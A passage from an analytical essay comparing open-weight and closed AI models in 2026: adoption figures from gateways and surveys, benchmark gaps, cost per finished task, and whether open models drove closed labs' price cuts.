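The calculation also assumes that test scores capture everything buyers care about and that switching costs nothing. Nagle accepts that switching can be expensive at first, because companies build a lot around the model they already use (Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Nagle and Yue argue that they are more willing than most to try open models, so the true saving could be larger.

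The estimated saving also implicitly assumes that prices would stay the same if most of the market switched to open models. Hosts of open models would need far more chips, which would probably raise their prices, and closed labs would probably cut theirs. Buyers could also have got some of the saving by switching to newer closed models that were better and cheaper than the ones they were using.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that, if open models hadn't existed, their users would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion across the whole market in 2025. This is a better guide to what open weights actually saved buyers, although it leaves out people who ran models on their own computers and any effect on closed models' prices. Nagle is the Linux Foundation's chief economist, so his employer benefits when companies adopt open technology, but the smaller figure hardly makes open models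 look good.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

Open models' share of tokens has risen sharply since that study. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of business tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by about July 2026. Park, citing a CNBC investigation in the news site Forkast, gives the same starting figure for Chinese models but a weekly peak of 46% by early July.

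The 4.5% is a misleading baseline for open models in general because it leaves out American and European ones. The investor Tunguz counted all open-weight models and found a 69% share in a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter. That is roughly triple Nagle and Yue's 21% from about a year earlier, whereas the RedMonk figures imply a fourteenfold rise.

Token counts also overstate how much spending has moved to open models. On Vercel's gateway, which is similar to OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In June they had 29% of the tokens but less than 4% of the spending, so tokens from closed models cost about ten times as much on average. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had about 12% of tokens and roughly half of all spending, according to an opinion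 piece in Fortune (2026).

Surveys of large companies measure spending more directly. According to kcalhoon's personal blog, Menlo Ventures found in 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what enterprises spent on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. That leaves at most 12% for open models and every other closed lab. Earlier that year, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that open models handled 13% of enterprise AI workloads, down from 19% six months before. These figures predate the surge on the gateways.

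Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic (Dataconomy), and the investment firm a16z has a stake in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) presents a16z's survey of 100 large companies, in which OpenAI had about 56% of spending, according to The Decoder. In each firm's survey, the company it had invested in came first. But both surveys found that open models had made little headway in large companies.

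Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for American businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for platforms that offer open models. Fortune (2026) reported that the share among businesses that spend on AI rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives a later figure of 6.4%. These figures include firms that use the platforms only for closed models, but leave out those that download open models or rent them from their usual cloud company.

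| Publisher | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens, summer 2025 | 21% |
| Tunguz | Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens, 2026 | 69% |
| RedMonk | Chinese open models' share of business tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 63% |
| Constellation Research | Open models' share of Vercel tokens, June 2026 | 29% |
| Constellation Research | Open models' share of Vercel spending, June 2026 | Under 4% |
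| Menlo Ventures | Open models' share of enterprise workloads, 2025 | 13% |
| Ramp | Share of AI-buying firms that pay for a platform with open models, August 2026 | 6.4% |

These results are compatible if a few companies use very many cheap tokens. In June, the median firm on such a platform spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Ramp counts each firm once, however many tokens it uses, whereas OpenRouter counts every token.

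In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. But open models reached production, meaning a service that people use, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on 20 November 2026 about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They said start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Three examples don't show how common the practice is, and the chairs had a reason to stress its spread because they want to bar the models from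 federal contract work. They also warned that removing the models later would take years. If so, switching is much harder for these companies than for someone who picks a different model on OpenRouter.

### How far behind are the best open models?

According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much at list price. It was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Epoch AI's index showed a gap of five points. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points, so at the same rate five points would be a lag of two to three months.

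The timing favored open models. Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the gap has probably widened. The gap tends to shrink as open developers catch up, then widen again with each new closed model.

An average score also hides large differences between tasks. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. But on professional tasks marked by experts, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the standard formula means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider still when models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Mozilla notes that the companies ran most of these tests themselves.

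### What does a finished task cost?

Prices per token can mislead because, as Thompson pointed out, some models use many more tokens to reach an answer. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports the full cost of a job in which AI agents write rules for detecting cyberattacks. The last column below shows the cost of a run divided by its score. The score measures the quality of the work, not the share of tasks completed, but the ratio allows a rough comparison of what buyers pay for useful results.

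| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per run | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open | 0.74 | $2 | $2.70 |
| Grok-4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 | $39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 | $72 |

By this measure, the open model was about 15 times cheaper than Grok and 27 times cheaper than Claude. But it needed more than the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages, and under that limit the leading open and closed models were too close to separate. The benchmark also covers only one specialised job, and other work may favour closed models.

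The model's bill is only part of what a task costs, because someone has to deal with the failures:

cost per finished task = cost of the model + failure rate × cost of a failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model costs $1 per task and fails 10% of the time, while an open one costs $0.10 and fails 15% of the time. If each failure takes $30 of an employee's time to fix, the average cost per finished task is $4.00 with the closed model and $4.60 with the open one. If each failure costs $5 to fix, the averages are $1.50 and $0.85. The open model is cheaper whenever a failure costs less than $18 to fix. This could explain much of Nagle and Yue's puzzle, since a small difference in reliability can outweigh a tenfold difference in price when failures are expensive to fix.

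Buyers can also save money with a small closed model. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Luna beat Fable 5 on a test of professional work and cost nearly 99% less per task. Comparing a cheap open model with an expensive closed one therefore overstates how much of the saving comes from openness.

Cheaper tasks haven't reduced companies' total AI bills. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose another 1.65% in October 2026, to a new peak.

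### Did open models force closed prices down?

Closed labs cut their prices repeatedly in the second half of 2026. Most of the dates and prices below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Prices are in dollars per million tokens, input first, then output.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek releases V4 Flash at $0.14 and $0.28 |
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6, and Sol at $5 and $30 |
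| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna to $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2 and $10 permanent |
| 16 August | DeepSeek raises its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts Sol to $4 and $20 for three months |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 |
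| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5 |

OpenAI's July price cut is the best evidence for pressure from open models. The largest reduction was on Luna, its cheapest model and the one most exposed to open competitors, while Sol's price did not change that day. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. At the top of the market, where open models were weaker, Astra launched in September at $10 and $50, the same prices as Fable 5 in June.

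Journalists made the same connection at the time. Two weeks before the cut, Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported that OpenAI was considering a large reduction to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, also counted Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 as a response to China. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both Chinese pressure and efficiency, which was the reason OpenAI gave.

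OpenAI's explanation accounts for only part of Luna's price cut. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that rewriting some of OpenAI's software helped reduce serving cost by 20%. A matching price cut would have lowered Luna's output price from $6 to $4.80 per million tokens, but OpenAI lowered it to $1.20. If the 20% applies to Luna and OpenAI doesn't sell it at a loss, serving a million output tokens cost at most $1.50 before the saving, so at least three quarters of the original price was margin. OpenAI also mentions improvements it doesn't quantify, so the margin may have been smaller.

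A company gives up that much margin only if it expects something in return, but the competitive threat could have come from another closed lab rather than from open-weight models. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic launched their cheaper September models within hours of each other. Better algorithms and cheaper serving also mattered, since Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this.

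Thompson attributes the closed labs' high prices to the chip shortage. If hosts of open models can't get enough chips either, they can't take many customers from the closed labs, however cheap their models are. DeepSeek's August price rise fits this view, but the closed labs' price cuts fit it less well, because a lab with no spare capacity gains little by attracting more customers. Efficiency gains may have eased the shortage, though. A model that needs 20% less computing per token can produce 25% more tokens on the same chips.

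Earlier evidence that open models lower the prices of closed ones is weak. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold closed models' prices down, but they couldn't test this, and prices within each model family barely changed during their study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggests that competition caused one large fall in the price of a given level of performance, but it doesn't separate the effect of open competitors from that of closed ones.

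*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This is a poor guide to what happens when one model gets cheaper, because the study compares different models and the expensive ones are usually better. If the same relationship did hold for a price cut, an 80% cut would increase Luna's use by about 10%, and OpenAI would lose nearly four fifths of its revenue from the model.

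Open models could lower prices even if few firms use them. Ramp found that its customers' average price per million tokens fell by 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 after the August cuts. It thought open models weren't the cause, since so few firms used them. But a closed lab may cut its price to stop customers from switching to open models, and if that works, few firms will use them. Ramp's average also falls when firms move from an expensive closed model to a cheaper one, even if no list price changes.

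Open models probably made the cuts to small closed models larger and earlier than they would otherwise have been. There is much less evidence that they lowered the price of the strongest models. Data on margins and on which prices fell would help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Closed lab's margin | Where prices should fall most |
|---|---|---|
| Open competitors | Falls | Models with a close open substitute, soon after its release |
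| Rivalry between closed labs | Falls | Models that compete with another lab's new release |
| Better algorithms or cheaper serving | Stays the same or rises | Models that became cheaper to run |
| More chips | Falls | Most models, once new data centres open |

To measure how much open weights lower rivals' prices, we would need OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose what each model cost to serve, how much spare capacity they had and what large customers paid after discounts. Researchers could then compare closed models that suddenly faced a good open substitute with those that didn't, as Haese and Peukert did with browsers. DeepSeek's price rise allows a similar test in reverse, because it made an open alternative more expensive. Five weeks later, OpenAI still launched the next version of Luna at half the price, so cheap open models can't have been the only pressure on its prices.
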